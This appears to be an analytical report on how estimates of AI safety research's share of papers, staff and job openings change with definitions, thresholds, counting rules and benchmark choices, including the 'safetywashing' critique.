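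The 2025 list has only 105 people at those companies: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and none at xAI. That would be about 1% of 11,000 employees. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where Mentat gives a reported figure of about 200 safety staff. Six months of hiring could hardly explain an eightfold difference. The larger figure probably includes jobs such as enforcing rules against misuse, but Olson's definition of a safety role isn't public.

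The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If a third of the 11,000 did research and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up about 10% of the research staff. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety.

### Staff and openings at the same company

A field's share of staff can differ greatly from its share of vacancies, as at OpenAI. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026) counted 58 openings in "Trust & Safety" and 195 in sales in May. It gave the sales openings as 29% of the total, which implies about 670 openings overall. Both sources are small and informal, so the figures are approximate.

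| OpenAI in 2026 | Safety | Total | Safety's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff, March | About 200 | About 4,500 | 4.4% |
| Openings, May | 58 | About 670 | 8.7% |

Part of the difference may come from definitions. "Trust and safety" usually means stopping users from abusing a product, while the 200 staff may include people who study how to align future models. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated count, found that OpenAI had an alignment team but wasn't publicly hiring for it. Counting only job openings at that time would therefore have put alignment's share at zero.

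Safety's share of job openings could differ from its share of staff even with identical definitions, because a team that is growing quickly advertises more jobs for its size. If safety teams advertised twice as many jobs per employee as the rest of OpenAI, their share of openings would be about 8.5%. High turnover has the same effect, because a team that replaces a fifth of its staff every year will keep advertising without growing.

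Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which means adding about 3,500. If nobody left and 8.7% of the new staff worked on safety, safety's share of staff would rise from 4.4% to 6.3%. If none of the new staff did, it would fall to 2.5%. The 670 openings don't show which is more likely, because OpenAI would need about five hires per opening to meet its target. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and a company may hire ten salespeople through one advertisement but only one safety researcher through another.

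## How much does the answer change when the categories change?

Two shares can differ because analysts counted different papers, covered different years, made different mistakes or defined the purpose differently. The effect of the definition is easiest to see when two teams sort the same papers. Silva and Oduro compared their safety labels with those Roytburg and Miller had given to papers from many of the same conferences. Of the 4,317 papers they could match by title, more than three times as many counted as safety research under the broader scheme as under the narrower one.

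### The same papers under two schemes

The rows below show how Roytburg and Miller labelled the matched papers under their broader scheme, and the columns show how Silva and Oduro sorted them at the screening stage.

| Label in the broader scheme | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
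| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

Under the narrower scheme, 1,368 of the 1,882 safety papers no longer count as safety research. About 583 of them fall under reliability instead, purely because the definitions differ. Roytburg and Miller follow an older technical tradition that treats robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety problems, while Silva and Oduro reserve the word "safety" for highly capable systems. Reading the papers more carefully wouldn't remove this difference.

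Another 604 papers went to general machine learning, mostly because words like "safe" have several meanings. Silva and Oduro's example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data and avoids actions that the data doesn't cover. This usually improves the system's performance, whether or not safety is at stake. Roytburg and Miller's search terms are prone to such matches because they include "testing", "validation" and "out-of-distribution". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety terms found 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%.

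Roytburg and Miller used Gemini to remove the false matches. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them. (The paper also gives a kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but they agreed on 111 of the 120, which is 92.5%, so this looks like raw agreement.) Both checkers used Roytburg and Miller's own definition, under which safety includes making advanced AI "robust, reliable", so their high agreement doesn't mean that another team would accept the labels. Nobody has read the 604 papers to find out how many are mistakes and how many are defensible under a broad definition of safety.

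The remaining 181 papers went to ethics, probably because many concern harmful or biased output from language models. Roytburg and Miller's instructions list a method for reducing harmful output as a clear example of safety. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models.

Ethics labels matched much better, at 81%. "Fairness" and "discrimination" have fewer unrelated technical meanings than "robustness" does, and many ethics papers appear at conferences devoted to the subject. The two schemes agreed on about 97% of papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, but on only 37% at NeurIPS. A published ethics share therefore depends less on whose definition is used than a safety share does.

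Roytburg and Miller count explainability as safety, so they classify 2,226 of the matched papers, or 52%, as safety research. Under the narrower scheme, 678 papers, or 16%, are in that category. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition add the reliability class, which raises the narrower total to about 1,508, or 35%, and closes just over half the gap between the two schemes.

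The broader scheme also misses papers that the narrower one includes. Silva and Oduro's screening found 3,172 safety papers across their whole collection, but only 678 are among the matched papers. Some of the others come from the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller didn't have, and title matching missed a few more. But the search terms or Gemini must have rejected many of the rest.

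Even one institution can define AI safety research in different ways. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* searched for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system its goals instead of writing them out). ETO, which CSET runs, also includes topics such as unwanted bias.

### Separating year, venue and definition

ETO classified 2% of papers from 2018 to 2023 as safety research. Over nearly the same period, 2019 to 2023, the conference tracker found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9%, which is less than half of ETO's share. Comparing ETO's 2% with the tracker's 8.3% for 2026 reverses the result, and could suggest that the leading conferences give safety four times as much attention as the rest of the field.

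The fourfold difference combines two changes that pull in opposite directions. The tracker's share rose almost ninefold, from 0.9% for 2019–2023 to 8.3% for 2026. The venues and the written definition stayed the same, apart from the missing NeurIPS papers, so this part reflects time. The other part is the gap between 2% and 0.9%, which mixes venue, definition and classifier errors. Published counts can't separate these, because they fill only two of the four cells that the comparison needs:

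| Share, about 2019–2023 | Narrow safety definition | Broad safety definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three leading conferences | 0.9% | Not measured |
| All English-language AI articles | Not measured | 2% |

An analyst could fill the top right cell by checking how many of the conference papers carry the safety label in ETO's published data. If 5% do, widening the definition would raise the conference share from 0.9% to 5%, and moving from the conferences to the whole field would lower it to 2%. If only 2% do, the wider definition would account for the entire gap between 0.9% and 2%.

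The bottom left cell matters too, because a wider definition may not have the same effect in every venue. Hardly any papers in farming journals concern misaligned advanced AI, but some test whether a crop-disease detector still works in bad light. A definition wide enough to include such tests could multiply the safety share in those journals by far more than at NeurIPS.

Changing the categories probably has a large effect on the conference figures. Under *Brainrot*'s wide definition, safety made up 9% of papers at similar conferences in 2022, compared with the tracker's 1.0%. But ETO's definition differs from both, so this ratio can't simply be used to fill the missing cell. Errors add further doubt, because if ETO's true share were 1%, near the bottom of the plausible range, there would be almost no gap to explain.

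### Thresholds

A paper can mention safety in one sentence or devote every page to it, so an analyst also has to decide how much of a paper must be about safety for it to count. In their screening stage, Silva and Oduro instructed the model to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and it put 4.6% of papers under safety. The second stage removed papers in which safety was only a side note, lowering the share to 3.1%.

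The threshold also changes the comparison between purposes. The second stage passed 69% of the safety candidates and 81% of the ethics candidates, so the ratio of ethics papers to safety papers rose from 1.6 to 1.9.

The threshold's effect on growth is larger. Silva and Oduro report that the stricter share ran about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the looser one in every year, and they conclude that the threshold didn't create the upward trend. They are right about the direction, but because the early shares are tiny, even a constant gap in percentage points greatly changes the growth ratio. Adding 1.5 points to the strict share in both 2020 and 2025 turns a thirteenfold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

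### Counting a paper once, twice or in parts

Suppose an analyst has 100 papers. Forty describe general methods with no particular purpose. Another 40 serve one purpose each: 20 serve commerce, 10 serve public benefit, 5 serve safety and 5 serve the military. The last 20 serve two purposes each: 12 serve safety and commerce, 6 serve commerce and public benefit, and 2 serve the military and public benefit.

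| Purpose | Single label | Multi-label | Fractions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 8% | 17% | 11% |
| Commerce | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Public benefit | 13% | 18% | 14% |
| Military | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| No particular purpose | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

The last column splits each two-purpose paper equally between its purposes. For the single-label column, the analyst judged 3 of the 12 papers on safety and commerce to be mainly about safety, and settled the other overlaps in the same way. A different tie-breaking rule could put safety's share anywhere from 5% to 17%, even if analysts agreed on what the papers contain.

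The counting rule matters less when few papers fit more than one category. Roytburg and Miller had only 609 papers that mixed safety and ethics. Safety makes up 2.8% of their whole collection if those papers are left out, 3.1% if each counts as half, and 3.4% if each counts in full. They also scored each mixed paper by its vocabulary, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75 for safety. An analyst could use those scores as fractions, but the scores measure the wording of the abstract, which may have little to do with how the researchers spent their time.

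### Work that serves safety and products at once

Even the researchers sometimes couldn't say how much of their effort served each purpose. In training on human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The same comparisons and computing time can make the model both safer and a better product.

Alignment training, which includes this work, accounts for 398 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers. Counting all of it as product research would lower safety's share from 3.1% to 2.6%, and counting half would give 2.9%.

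In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about such work with measurement by studying benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. For 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured 71% of the variation among the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

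| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to draw out harmful answers | −0.31 |
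| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could raise scores on those simply by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say it happens when people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, when companies under public pressure report whichever safety scores have improved, and when researchers describe capabilities work as safety to win grants. Each of these would also inflate an estimate of safety's share of research if the estimate relied on authors' affiliations or stated aims.

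Ren and colleagues counted benchmarks and left out fields without established ones, such as transparency, so their result doesn't show that half of safety research is really capabilities research. The figure of half also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it to test ways of supervising AI. A project that improves the supervision while holding the model fixed could be real safety research, even though bigger models get better GPQA scores.

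Ren and colleagues give a similar example, the Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's stated probabilities. When researchers compare different models, the score mostly follows accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. When they compare techniques on a single model, it may isolate how well the model judges its own uncertainty. A benchmark that poorly measures safety progress across the industry can therefore still be a sensible measure for a particular paper.

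Readers raised another problem in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the companion post to *Safetywashing*. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so a correlation between capability and safety may only reflect that the two improved together. Choosing different models could also change the correlation. A co-author accepted that the results depend on the models and don't show a causal link, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding the safety problems that bigger models won't solve.

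Later work supports the complaint about the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether an AI agent behaved unsafely. The correlation between how often models correctly cleared harmless behaviour and their scores on a general knowledge test was 0.85 for the first nine models, but 0.16 once the sample grew to twenty. For the same twenty models, the benchmark's headline measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test. The headline measure is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models with usable results.

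The basic finding has held up better. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. More capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests remained distinct from capability.

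*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined eight safety benchmarks and found that a single underlying safety score explained 47% of the differences between models, while three scores, for strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling harm in context, explained 77%. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

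If the properties that researchers call safety don't rise and fall together, reporting safety research as one total loses important information. A 3% share could be mostly work on truthfulness, which may improve anyway as models grow, or mostly work on weapons knowledge, where the danger grows with capability. Correlations between these properties can help an analyst decide which subfields to report separately, but they can't be used to determine a paper's purpose.

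### Are the shares arbitrary?

A sceptic could reasonably say that these numbers measure little besides the analyst's choices. ETO calls its figures estimates, and Roytburg and Miller accept that dividing the field differently could change the results. The problem extends beyond safety research. Independent searches for research on the same UN goal found mostly different papers, and the surveillance share of computer vision was 5.5% or 90% depending on what counted as surveillance.

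People usually reply that a fixed definition still reveals change. If a broad safety definition always caught three times as many papers as a narrow one, its share would be three times as large every year, but both shares would grow at the same rate.

The choice of category clearly affects how fast safety research appears to grow. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023 under ETO's broad definition, while the tracker's narrow definition shows an elevenfold rise at three conferences between 2019 and 2023, from 9 to 101. Some of that difference comes from the venues covered and the small starting number. But the growth Silva and Oduro measured fell from thirteenfold to fourfold when they used the looser threshold on the same collection of papers.

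Fixed wording doesn't guarantee a fixed category either, since "highly capable systems" came to cover far more of the field as language models spread.

A share quoted without its definition is unreliable, and so are precise growth rates. The direction of change is much more reliable, because the safety count rose under both the broad and narrow definitions and at both thresholds. Comparisons between countries or conferences can also be informative if the same definition is applied to both sides and the classifier works equally well on each.

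### Reporting several definitions at once

Since no definition suits every reader, an analyst can publish the share under several. Silva and Oduro's published counts make this possible for their 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025:

| What counts | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Narrow safety, without interpretability and monitoring | 1,403 | 2.0% |
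| Narrow safety, without alignment training | 1,784 | 2.6% |
| Narrow safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Narrow safety, looser threshold | 3,172 | 4.6% |
| Narrow safety and ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Narrow safety and ethics, looser threshold | 8,374 | 12.1% |

The largest share is about 300 times the smallest, even though the papers and the team are the same. Adding the reliability class would raise the largest share further. Readers worried about catastrophe and readers worried about discrimination can each find the relevant row and see how much of their disagreement comes from how they define the categories.

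Readers can calculate totals for their own categories only if the analyst records more than a yes or a no for each paper. ETO's single safety label doesn't let a reader remove fairness or add privacy, but separate labels for topics such as fairness, robustness and interpretability would allow such changes. Detailed labels cost more. Silva and Oduro cut the cost of sorting by about 81% by running their long instructions only on papers that had passed screening, so the papers they placed under reliability have no topic labels. A reader who wants to count robustness but not explainability would have to sort those papers again.

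Publishing seven shares also lets people quote whichever one suits their argument. An analyst can limit this by choosing a headline definition before seeing the results and by using the same denominator and counting rule for every published row. If the definition has to change because the field has changed or the old one worked badly, the analyst can publish both versions for several overlapping years, so readers can tell whether a change in the share comes from the new definition or from a real shift in research.
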